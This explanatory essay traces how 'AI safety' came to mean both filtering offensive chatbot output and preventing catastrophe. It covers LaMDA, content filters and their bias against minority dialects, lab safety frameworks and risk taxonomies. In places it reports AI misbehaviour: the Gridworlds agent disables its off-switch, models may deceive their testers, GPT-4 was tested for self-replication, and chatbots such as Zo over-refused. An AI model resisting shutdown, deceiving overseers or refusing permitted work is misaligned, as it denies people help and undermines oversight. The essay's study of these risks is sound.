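By January 2022 Google had turned the safety promise in its 2018 principles into instructions for raters. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of chatbot models, the largest with 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The paper reuses the wording of that promise as the heading for a list of things the chatbot should never say, including gratuitous profanity, sexually suggestive content, investment tips, promotion of alcohol or gambling, and explicit instructions for harmful activities such as human trafficking. Two further headings cover hatred or unfairness towards groups of people, and misinformation or opinions likely to cause strong disagreement.

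To teach LaMDA these rules, Google collected about 8,000 conversations with it, containing 48,000 of its replies. Some participants chatted naturally, some raised sensitive subjects, and some tried to make it break the rules. Three raters judged each reply. A reply scored 1 if, for every rule, at least two raters agreed that it didn't break that rule, and 0 otherwise. The raters found about 13.5% of the replies unsafe.

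Google used these labels to train LaMDA to predict how raters would judge its draft replies. For each user message, the model drafts several replies and estimates the chance that each one is safe. The system discards drafts that fall below a threshold, ranks the rest by how sensible, specific and interesting they are, and sends the top-ranked one. In one published conversation, LaMDA looks up Ford's share price and then repeatedly declines to tell an increasingly insistent user whether to buy the stock.

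The test set was 1,458 turns from conversations in which people had tried to provoke the model.

| Model size (parameters) | Safe replies before fine-tuning | Safe replies in the final version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 84.8% | 93.8% |
| 8 billion | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| 137 billion | 88.0% | 95.2% |

Making the model almost 70 times bigger raised its safety score by about three points, while fine-tuning raised it by at least six at every size. On the largest model, fine-tuning cut unsafe replies in the test set from about 175 to about 70, a real improvement from a small amount of data. The result also illustrates why product teams found this kind of safety attractive to work on, since they could measure it and improve it.

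Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that their scale can't tell bad replies from terrible ones. A reply with a gratuitous obscenity scores 0, and so does one that explains how to traffic people. A model could therefore improve its score by swearing less without becoming any safer in the cases that matter most. The researchers also acknowledge that most of the people they asked to attack the model found common problems and missed rare ones, which could have "potentially severe consequences". They leave malicious use to future research. They describe their work as a process for "AI value alignment, at a high level", so frontier labs weren't the only ones using that vocabulary.

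### Filters for sale

Within two years of LaMDA, companies were selling or giving away filters that any developer could add to a model. Microsoft released Azure AI Content Safety in October 2023. Meta followed in December with Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter language model that labels user requests and chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. Amazon made Bedrock Guardrails generally available in April 2024.

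| Product | Main categories | What the developer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | How severe the text must be before the filter blocks it |
| Llama Guard | Violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, criminal planning | The categories themselves, which are written in ordinary English |
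| Bedrock Guardrails | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct, attempts to trick the model | Filter strength, forbidden topics and forbidden words |

Azure scores the severity of text from 0 to 7, though by default it reports only four levels (0, 2, 4 and 6). This partly fixes LaMDA's problem of scoring every violation alike. Bedrock's low, medium and high settings depend on the classifier's confidence instead of severity, so they aren't comparable to Azure's levels. On the low setting, Bedrock blocks only text that is almost certainly in a forbidden category, and on the high setting it also blocks doubtful cases. A mild but unmistakable insult should therefore get a low score from Azure, while Bedrock could block it even on the low setting.

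The blocklist survived as well. Bedrock lets customers upload their own forbidden words and comes with a ready-made option for profanity.

These categories resemble the lists that Amazon and Google had drawn up for their own chatbots, but with more emphasis on crime. Meta's Llama Guard 2, released in April 2024, added one category for medical, financial and other specialised advice, and another for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A product that grew out of efforts to stop chatbots swearing now also covered catastrophic misuse, although the new category isn't evidence that the filter can stop such misuse.

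### Where to set the threshold

An example with invented numbers shows the drawbacks of moving a filter's threshold. A shop's chatbot handles 100,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are offensive. A classifier scores each message from 0 to 1, and the shop blocks every message that scores above the threshold.

| Threshold | Offensive messages blocked | Offensive messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
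|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 400 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 850 | 150 | 990 |
| 0.2 | 950 | 50 | 4,950 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 250 more offensive messages but wrongly blocks 891 more harmless ones, about 3.6 for each additional offensive message caught. Lowering it further to 0.2 catches only 100 more and wrongly blocks another 3,960, about 40 for each. The second reduction makes sense only if missing an offensive message is at least 40 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The owner of a children's game might well think it is, but a health charity whose users need to mention parts of the body would not.

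The balance also depends on how common offensive messages are. About 26% of the utterances in Khatri and colleagues' test were offensive, which is one reason their best filter was right about 90% of the utterances it flagged. If the shop used the same filter with the same error rates, the filter would catch 920 of the 1,000 offensive messages and flag 2,970 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Only 24% of the flagged messages would be offensive, so most of the customers the filter blocked would have done nothing wrong.

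### Whose words the filters removed

Blocking affects some customers more than others. In 2021, two groups of researchers found that detoxification, which means changing a model or its outputs to make its text less toxic, did the most damage to text by and about minorities.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, a frontier lab, scored training documents with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw. They then trained new models without the documents that scored above a limit. Limits of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. The team also tried filtering the model's outputs and steering it away from toxic text during generation.

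By the standard measure, the original model had a 44% chance of producing something toxic at least once in 25 attempts when given an inoffensive opening. Combining all three methods with the strictest limit cut that chance to 1%. Human raters agreed that the models had become less toxic, but they found that most of the outputs Perspective still scored as very toxic after strong detoxification weren't toxic. For the model trained with the strictest limit, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

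The side effects show up in the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The original model predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well (a loss of 3.412 against 3.414). Filtering the training data made it worse at predicting sentences about women than about men. Of the ethnic groups compared, the original model was best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering increased the loss most for that text. The loss also rose more for tweets in African-American English, which the original model already predicted poorly, than for tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English.

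The second group, Xu, Pathak and colleagues at Berkeley and the University of Washington, published *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* in 2021. They used pairs of inoffensive tweets that expressed the same thing in African-American English and White-aligned English, so differences in subject matter were less likely to explain the results. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among, so a higher figure means the model predicts the text less well. One detoxification method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for inoffensive tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 for inoffensive tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With another method, they increased the strength of detoxification step by step. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for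 White-aligned English, and at the strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high. A company would be unlikely to release a model detoxified that strongly, but the bias grew with the strength of detoxification for every method they tested this way.

Xu and colleagues blame the labels in the classifier's training data. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse is also aimed at minorities, so the names of minority groups are unusually common in toxic comments, and a classifier trained on those comments learns to treat the names themselves as signs of toxicity. Advertising filters had a similar problem. Griffin describes an investigation of YouTube which found that videos lost their adverts over words such as "gay", while otherwise identical videos with those words changed kept them. Microsoft's chatbot Zo was too cautious about religion,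 refusing to discuss Islam though it would discuss Christianity, but it still produced offensive output such as "Heck women:(".

Welbl and colleagues found that filtering only a model's outputs, without changing its training data, barely changed the loss for any group. But they also proved that a prejudiced filter could have just as small an effect. If a filter accepts at least a share ε of what the model writes, it can't raise the loss per token (a word or part of a word) by more than −ln(ε)/n, where n is the length of the text in tokens. With ε at 10% and a text of 100 tokens, the limit is about 0.023, however prejudiced the filter is. A filter that rejected every sentence about actresses could pass this check, so a company has to look at which messages its filter blocks and whose they are.

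Later work addressed the causes in several ways. For LaMDA, Google tried to recruit a more varied group of raters, and 27% of those who judged safety were Black or African American. That might reduce mistakes about dialect, but Thoppilan and colleagues didn't examine how groups of raters disagreed, and none of LaMDA's main scores compares dialects. In 2022 researchers at Microsoft and several universities released ToxiGen, a set of about 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups, some toxic and some harmless. Because the set includes many harmless sentences about groups such as Muslims or gay people, a classifier trained on it should be less likely to treat mentions of those groups as evidence of abuse. XSTest, a benchmark from 2023, measures excessive caution directly, using safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

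Meta changed its approach to training data with Llama 2, released in July 2023, and chose not to filter the data for toxicity. It did so partly because aggressive filtering can erase demographic groups from the data, and because a model trained on hate speech is better at recognising it. Meta relied instead on fine-tuning after the initial training, and later offered Llama Guard to developers who also wanted a filter. This approach avoids the damage that Welbl and colleagues found in models trained on filtered text, but it leaves developers to check whose speech the output filter blocks.

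## The frontier labs' view: safety as preventing catastrophe

The catastrophic-risk view is about harms that may leave no chance to correct the mistake, such as an engineered pandemic or a very capable system that its developers can no longer control. Applied teams, by contrast, can usually learn from their mistakes. Microsoft shut Tay down within a day, and once researchers found that toxicity filters rated text containing the word "gay" as more toxic, other teams could test for the problem.

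### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) begins by forecasting rapid progress in AI. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, which means doubling roughly every three and a half months, compared with every two years under Moore's law, the rule of thumb for computer chips. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders had worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as its developers add computing power and data. Anthropic saw plenty of room for more growth, since training a leading model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope. Models had already overcome some supposed barriers, such as logical reasoning, and AI tools were starting to speed up AI research.

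Scaling laws are weaker evidence than they may sound, because they predict average performance and Anthropic says that large models can change suddenly and unpredictably. A lab may therefore know that its next model will be better without knowing whether it will be better at virology. But the general forecast has held up well. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gives OpenAI's scores on a hacking exercise as 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for another of its models in November.

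Training from human feedback works only while people can judge a model's answers, and Anthropic worries about models whose answers people can't judge, much as a chess novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. If a model were far more competent than human experts and had goals that conflicted with human interests, the people rating its answers might approve plans they didn't understand.

Solving today's problems does not show that more powerful models will be safe, because some failures may appear only in models that understand their situation well enough to deceive the people testing them. Anthropic warns that the worst case might look like the best case until somebody builds a very powerful system.

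Finally, some failures would be impossible to undo. When OpenAI chose which risks to track most closely in 2025, one of its criteria was that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel it at once or that no feasible remedy would exist. A company that sells a biased speech recogniser can retrain it and apologise, but there is no equivalent fix for a pandemic.

Anthropic conceded that people who think they are working on one of history's biggest developments have nearly always been wrong, "often laughably so", and that its whole view "may be completely wrongheaded". It thought the view was more likely right than wrong, and argued that even a plausible chance of such large effects justified serious preparation. It didn't think the danger had arrived, and its chief science officer told US senators in his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023)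 that the systems then available posed no "imminent concern".

How much this view conflicts with the product-harm view depends on how hard the safety problem turns out to be. In Anthropic's optimistic scenario, existing training methods are largely sufficient, and the main risks are larger versions of familiar ones, including toxicity, deliberate misuse and lost jobs, most of which an applied team would recognise. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so a safety lab's job is to gather evidence of this and warn others. Anthropic planned research that would be useful in all three scenarios rather than assuming any one of them.

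Outsiders have most reason to distrust the step from "this technology may be very dangerous" to "we should build it". Anthropic argues that the worst problems may arise only in models near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers need access to both. It admits that this could speed up what it fears. As evidence of restraint, it says that it trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for research, deploying it only after the gap with other companies' public models had narrowed. The conclusion that it should build these models is convenient for a company that sells them. But the case that the danger is real doesn't depend on that conclusion, and someone could accept that case and still think nobody should build these systems.

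### The view before 2023

OpenAI had committed itself to much of this in its April 2018 Charter. The Charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promised that if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be the other project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

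That is a threshold of sorts, but the Charter gave no way to estimate the odds and named no one to judge whether a rival qualified. The Charter's wording stayed in use longer than its procedures. The *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) still told senators that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

The Charter also predicted that safety and security concerns would lead OpenAI to publish less. GPT-2 was the first prominent case. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters but released only a 124-million-parameter version, because it worried that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse and spam. It released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November, while outside researchers studied possible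 misuse. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

In August, two researchers at Brown University trained their own model the same size as GPT-2 with about $50,000 worth of computing. Holding back a model achieves little once others can copy it that cheaply. OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 looks excessive, and none of the harms it feared was a catastrophe in the sense it later adopted. One of them, abusive text, was what Amazon was filtering for the Alexa Prize. But the staged release established a habit of studying a model's dangers before deciding how widely to share it.

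DeepMind's early safety research was mostly about misalignment. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues, tested learning agents in eight small simulated worlds. In most of them, the agent receives a visible score, and the researchers keep a hidden one that reflects what they really want. In one world, the researchers may interrupt the agent on a certain square, but the agent can press a button that disables the interruption. An agent that presses the button reaches its goal more reliably and so earns more visible reward, but it has learned to avoid being switched off. Neither of the two leading algorithms tested handled the eight worlds satisfactorily.

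This is a small example of misalignment. A toy agent that learns to press a button is evidence that the problem is possible, but not strong evidence of how a very capable system would behave. In 2018 DeepMind's safety team divided its work into specification (giving a system the right objective), robustness (coping with surprises and attacks) and assurance (monitoring and controlling a system in use). Jan Leike, who led the 2017 paper, later headed alignment at OpenAI.

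### Insults and weapons in the same research

Anthropic's early research was about building a pleasant chatbot, which sounds much more ordinary than preventing catastrophe. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. To be harmless, it had to avoid offensive or discriminatory language and refuse to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. Amazon's chatbot researchers could have accepted all of these requirements.

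For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers hold two sets of conversations with a model. In one set, the workers chose the more helpful of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful reply. Helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes conflicted, because a model that had learned too much caution evaded questions it should have answered. Product filters with strict thresholds have the same problem.

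Anthropic had two reasons for doing this work. It saw toxicity and bias as ways that models already failed to do what their makers intended, and thought some of these failures might resemble the problems of much stronger models. It also expected to build its later safety methods on the ones it was developing for current assistants. People worried about catastrophe had argued over whether training from human feedback, which also makes models more profitable, "really" counted as safety research, and Anthropic said it did. But practice on small harms helps with larger ones only if the lessons carry over, and the chess argument gives a reason to doubt that all of them will.

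OpenAI covered both kinds of harm in the system card it published with GPT-4 in March 2023, a public account of the model's risks and what OpenAI had done about them. The card dealt with hate speech, bias, privacy and false statements, as well as weapons, cyberattacks and the possibility that the model would seek power. OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts. After training, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for forbidden content. On a standard set of prompts, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

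OpenAI (2023) summarised the tests for dangerous capabilities in an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit:

- **Weapons.** Red teamers put the same questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to GPT-4 and to search engines. They concluded that GPT-4 alone wasn't enough to make anyone capable of building such a weapon, but in some cases it shortened the research by several hours without losing accuracy.
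- **Cyberattacks.** The model could explain some security flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at exploiting them. Given background on a target, it wrote realistic messages for tricking people.
- **Self-replication.** The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tried to get early versions to acquire resources and copy themselves. They were ineffective at it.

The two halves of the card use different kinds of evidence. OpenAI could report toxicity as a rate over a large set of prompts and compare it with an older model's rate. The weapons finding relied on experts' judgment of answers to questions they had chosen themselves. It was also expressed in hours saved, which are hard to interpret because a few hours matter much less to someone who has a year than to someone who has a weekend.

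OpenAI also removed hate speech and adult content from its training data, as some applied teams did. OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board reviewed GPT-4 before its release. Each company needed the board's approval to deploy models above a certain level of capability.

### OpenAI's three safety teams

By the end of October 2023, OpenAI had divided its safety work by how capable the models were:

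- **Current models:** the Safety Systems team worked on deploying the company's best existing models, such as those behind ChatGPT, safely.
- **Frontier models:** the Preparedness team measured and forecast the catastrophic risks of the models coming next.
- **Superintelligence:** the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 and closed in May 2024, studied how to control systems much smarter than people.

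The division makes sense because the available methods differ. People can supervise and correct a current chatbot. OpenAI expected this to fail for superintelligence because people would not be able to reliably judge what such a system was doing. Preparedness sat between the two and dealt with dangers that nobody had yet seen but that researchers could begin to test for.

The lines between the teams weren't fixed. Once a frontier model is released, it becomes a current model, and a filter against questions about weapons has to work in the same product as a filter against insults. The Preparedness team therefore had to call on Safety Systems when it recommended safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes.

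### The first three frontier safety frameworks

The labs put the catastrophic-risk view into practice through promises of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of these policies, dates the idea to 2023 and credits it to METR, a non-profit that evaluates models. Twelve developers had published such a policy by the time of the comparison.

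The table uses "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Catastrophic misuse, and models that cause destruction against their designers' intent | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research |
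| Thresholds | AI Safety Levels 1 to 3, with higher levels undefined | Low, medium, high and critical in each area | One or two "critical capability levels" in each area |
| When to test | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Every twofold rise in effective compute, and after major advances in algorithms | Every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning |
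| Safeguards | At level 3, much tighter security, and no release if top red teamers find a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse | With safeguards in place, no release above medium and no further development above high | Graded measures for security and deployment, with a response plan once tests give warning |
| Who decides | A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy and the board approves changes | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | Not named |

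The testing intervals differ more than they seem to. If a lab increased effective compute 24-fold, OpenAI's rule would require tests at 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the original level, Anthropic's at 4 and 16 times, and Google DeepMind's only at 6 times (leaving aside tests scheduled by date). A dangerous ability that emerged at 10 times would show up in OpenAI's or Anthropic's test at 16 times, but Google DeepMind would not have to test again until 36 times.

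Anthropic modelled its levels on the US rules for handling dangerous germs. A level 2 model shows early signs of danger, such as giving instructions for a biological weapon, but the information is unreliable or no better than a search engine's. Claude was at this level in 2023. A level 3 model substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows some ability to act on its own. The policy required Anthropic to pause training if models advanced faster than the safeguards for the next level. Anthropic told customers that the policy wouldn't change current uses of Claude. It also compared the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before they sell a product, which presents preventing catastrophe as a very demanding kind of product safety.

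Under its framework, OpenAI rated each model before and after applying safeguards. A model that could help a student make a weapon would score "high" before safeguards, but OpenAI could still release it if refusals, filters or restricted access lowered the score to "medium". For the pre-safeguard score, staff had to test versions they had tuned for misuse, since an attacker might do the same. If a model reached "critical", OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that it wouldn't begin a task at that level of danger unless explicitly told to.

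OpenAI's sample scorecard used X in place of numbers in its thresholds, such as security professionals finding "<X% more bugs" with the model's help. OpenAI said the scorecard was only an illustration and called its thresholds speculative. It was also hard to see how some of the thresholds could be tested. "High" persuasion, for example, meant content as effective as a "country-wide change agent". The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, would assess the evidence, but the company's leadership appointed its members and could make decisions without it (OpenAI).

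OpenAI avoided the word "scaling" because a better algorithm can make a model much more capable with no increase in scale, as the company explained before the UK summit. Google DeepMind's first framework was the least developed of the three. The company described what should happen when a model approached a critical level but did not assign the final decision to anyone. It aimed to have the framework fully in place by early 2025.

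### Biological weapons, from test to release

OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 gives the clearest account of how a feared harm leads to a decision. The framework applies to biological weapons as follows.

1. **Set the threshold.** A model is "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. A model is "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself with laboratory equipment.
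2. **Test the model.** Staff use a version that almost never refuses, since the aim is to measure what an attacker could get out of it. Automated tests cover the process from the first idea to the release of the agent, including how to solve problems in the laboratory. Each has a score, fixed beforehand, that suggests the model has crossed the threshold.
3. **Judge the result.** The Safety Advisory Group reads a Capabilities Report and decides whether the model has reached High. If the answer is unclear, it can ask for slower work, such as a study in a real laboratory.
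4. **Add safeguards.** OpenAI can train the model to refuse even under attack, monitor users and ban some of them, or restrict access to people it trusts. It must measure how well each safeguard works, for instance by the effort that red teamers need to defeat it. It also has to secure the model against theft.
5. **Decide.** The advisory group says whether the remaining risk is low enough. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and may accept some risk. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

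Step 2 is difficult. One of OpenAI's sample tests from 2023 compared people who wrote instructions for a biological agent using a search engine with people who also had the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 50 people succeed with the search engine and 14 of another 50 succeed with both. The model appears to raise the success rate by 8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 9 points to a rise of about 25. A lender can reduce this kind of uncertainty by looking up more old loans, but here each extra result requires another trained volunteer. The graders also have only the written instructions to judge, because nobody will make the weapon to test them.

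OpenAI has used the procedure on a product. According to Axios, the company warned in June 2025 that coming models might reach a High rating in biology, and in July it released ChatGPT Agent with that rating. The agent can use websites and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI called the rating a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The rating changed the conditions of the release but didn't prevent it, which is how the framework is meant to work.

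Anthropic reached a similar point two months earlier, when it activated its level 3 safeguards for some models. Anthropic (2026) calls what it had learned about biology a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show it was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but those results were also ambiguous, and companies have stronger models by the time such studies end. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. That seems the right response to the doubt, but it also means Anthropic had to use its judgment about a threshold that was supposed to trigger action automatically.

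### What replaced the first versions

| Company | Policy in 2026 | Main changes since the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Separates its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry; adds public goals and regular risk reports |
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | Drops persuasion, keeps only the High and Critical levels, adds reports on safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Adds risks from misalignment and manipulation, raises security requirements, adds a governance section |

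Anthropic's first changes were modest. After the first year it admitted to some small breaches, including a round of tests that finished three days late, and in October 2024 it extended the interval between tests to six months. In May 2025, the month it activated the level 3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders (Anthropic). Anthropic called this a minor revision, although employees who might steal a model are a significant threat.

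Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the original had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic now thought that it might be unable to meet the demands of the higher levels alone. For example, the research organisation RAND said that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and ambiguous test results made it hard to argue that they should do more. Anthropic chose to publish what it would do regardless of others separately from what it thought the whole industry should do, rather than define the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to comply. Many of its plans are now public goals on which it will grade itself. It also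 publishes risk reports every three to six months, and outsiders must review some of them.

This is more candid than quietly weakening a definition, but it is a weaker promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay giving its author's personal views, predicts that some people will be upset by the move away from "hard commitments" and notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. In April the company added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate.

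Frontier labs evidently differed on where to draw the line between offensive products and dangerous ones. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a catastrophic risk because it didn't meet the company's new definition of severe harm, and left it to rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI, 2025). Five months later, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). OpenAI also covers harmful manipulation in a separate document explaining its compliance with new laws in California and the European Union.

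OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research. It also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It had to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

Google DeepMind's precautions against deceptive models date from its February 2025 framework. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the 2026 version an improvement but calls its governance section "thin" and says the company still relies mainly on its own judgment.

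In August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might be Critical for cybersecurity. This was the first time it had faced Critical, the top level of its framework. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. After the evidence about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and allowed some work on Astra to continue under stricter security (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and described the safeguards for Astra's release (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

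Part of the danger now came from developing and testing a model inside the company, before any customer had used it. OpenAI said it needed to go beyond the existing framework. By late September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wanted developers to document their safety case before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It was working on a new framework to put this into practice.

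## Proposals to combine the two meanings or give them separate names

Researchers at DeepMind tried to fit the harms of language models into a single scheme a year before ChatGPT came out. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, sorted 21 risks into six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity, such as a model's assumption that every family has a mother and a father
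- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation, including bad medical or legal advice
- malicious uses, from personalised scams to computer code for viruses and weapon systems
- harms from human-like chatbots, such as users trusting them too much
- automation, unequal access and environmental damage

A broad list is useful because a fix for one harm can make another worse. Weidinger and colleagues warn that measures against toxic speech can make a model perform worse for some social groups. Welbl's team at DeepMind found this effect that year when it filtered training data. A company that tracked only toxicity would count the filtered model as an improvement.

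But the list left out superintelligence and any risk that seemed to depend on capabilities several years away. Help with weapons was part of one of the 21 risks, and misalignment wasn't included. These omissions were defensible for a survey begun in 2020, but they meant that a frontier lab's list consisted mostly of applied teams' concerns. The list was also influential, and *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue that draws on many earlier lists of AI risks, used it as its starting framework.

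### Testing at three levels

Two years later, members of the same group turned to the question of how to test for these harms. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed three layers of evaluation and used misinformation as their example:

1. **Capability.** Testers measure how often the model gets facts wrong.
2. **Human interaction.** Researchers study whether people believe the errors, which may depend on who those people are and whether the product labels AI-generated content.
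3. **Systemic impact.** Researchers look for effects on society, such as falling trust in shared sources of news. These depend partly on whether fact-checkers and other authoritative sources exist.

The layers also apply to biological weapons. In the first, capability testing, experts check whether a model's instructions are accurate. The second includes OpenAI's comparison of people who had only a search engine with people who also had the model. The third would include whether companies that sell DNA screen their orders, but it is much less useful for catastrophes, because nobody can responsibly release a model and wait to see whether it causes a pandemic. Weidinger and colleagues suggest using forecasts and comparable technologies when direct evidence isn't available.

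They also collected all the evaluations that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 2023. Three-quarters of these tested text, and most covered only the first layer. Coverage was especially thin for areas such as privacy, dangerous information, manipulation, jobs and the environment, so researchers had neglected harms that concern each view.

The 2023 scheme came closer to including misalignment. It defined one area, human autonomy and integrity, to include AI systems "circumventing meaningful human control". But the four specific risks under that heading were unauthorised use of someone's likeness, manipulation, overreliance and misuse of other people's work, none of which was a model resisting its developers.

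Google DeepMind then applied the combined approach to Gemini, its main family of models. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) reports that tests for "established harms", such as bias and threats to children, shared methods and infrastructure with tests for "emerging risks", such as help with biological weapons. For critical categories, testers used prompts that the development team hadn't seen before the company decided on a release. This makes it harder for developers to tailor a model to the tests, which is equally a problem for hate speech and weapons.

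The company's oversight was less unified than its testing. One council of senior staff reviewed work on ethical and safety grounds, and another, the AGI Safety Council, dealt with extreme risks. A month after this account appeared, Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, which covered only severe risks.

Roytburg and Miller want researchers to go further and build shared programmes, starting where the two fields already overlap. Ethics researchers who study transparency and safety researchers who study interpretability are both trying to understand how opaque models work. But Roytburg and Miller also argue that a truly safe system must be just, which settles by definition whether safety includes justice. If a model reliably refused to help with a nerve agent but misunderstood many Black speakers, its developer couldn't tell from the label "unsafe" which problem to fix.

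### What the shared lists leave out

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers, set out to turn a list of harms into a standard industry test. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presented 13 categories of hazard, with tests for seven. It mentioned "rogue AI agents" as a possible existential threat but gave them no category. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which has 12 categories and lists weapons of mass destruction alongside hate, defamation, privacy and sexual content.

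The *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in July 2024, lists 12 risks. They include access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as harmful bias, hateful content, loss of privacy and "confabulation", NIST's word for hallucination. NIST left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems, much as DeepMind's researchers had in 2021.

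| | Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Weidinger and colleagues, 2023 | NIST, 2024 | MLCommons, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or toxic content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias between groups | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but a study was under way |
| Environmental damage | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Help with weapons | Yes, through computer code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model that pursues unintended aims | No | Only in a general definition | No | No |

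These lists combine the product-harm view with about half of the catastrophic-risk view. Misuse is easy to add because testers can treat a request for nerve gas much like a request for a racist joke, as a harmful request the model should refuse. Misalignment is harder to add because it isn't a kind of content. MLCommons tests one prompt and one reply at a time, so a model could pass every test and still pursue the wrong aim on a long task.

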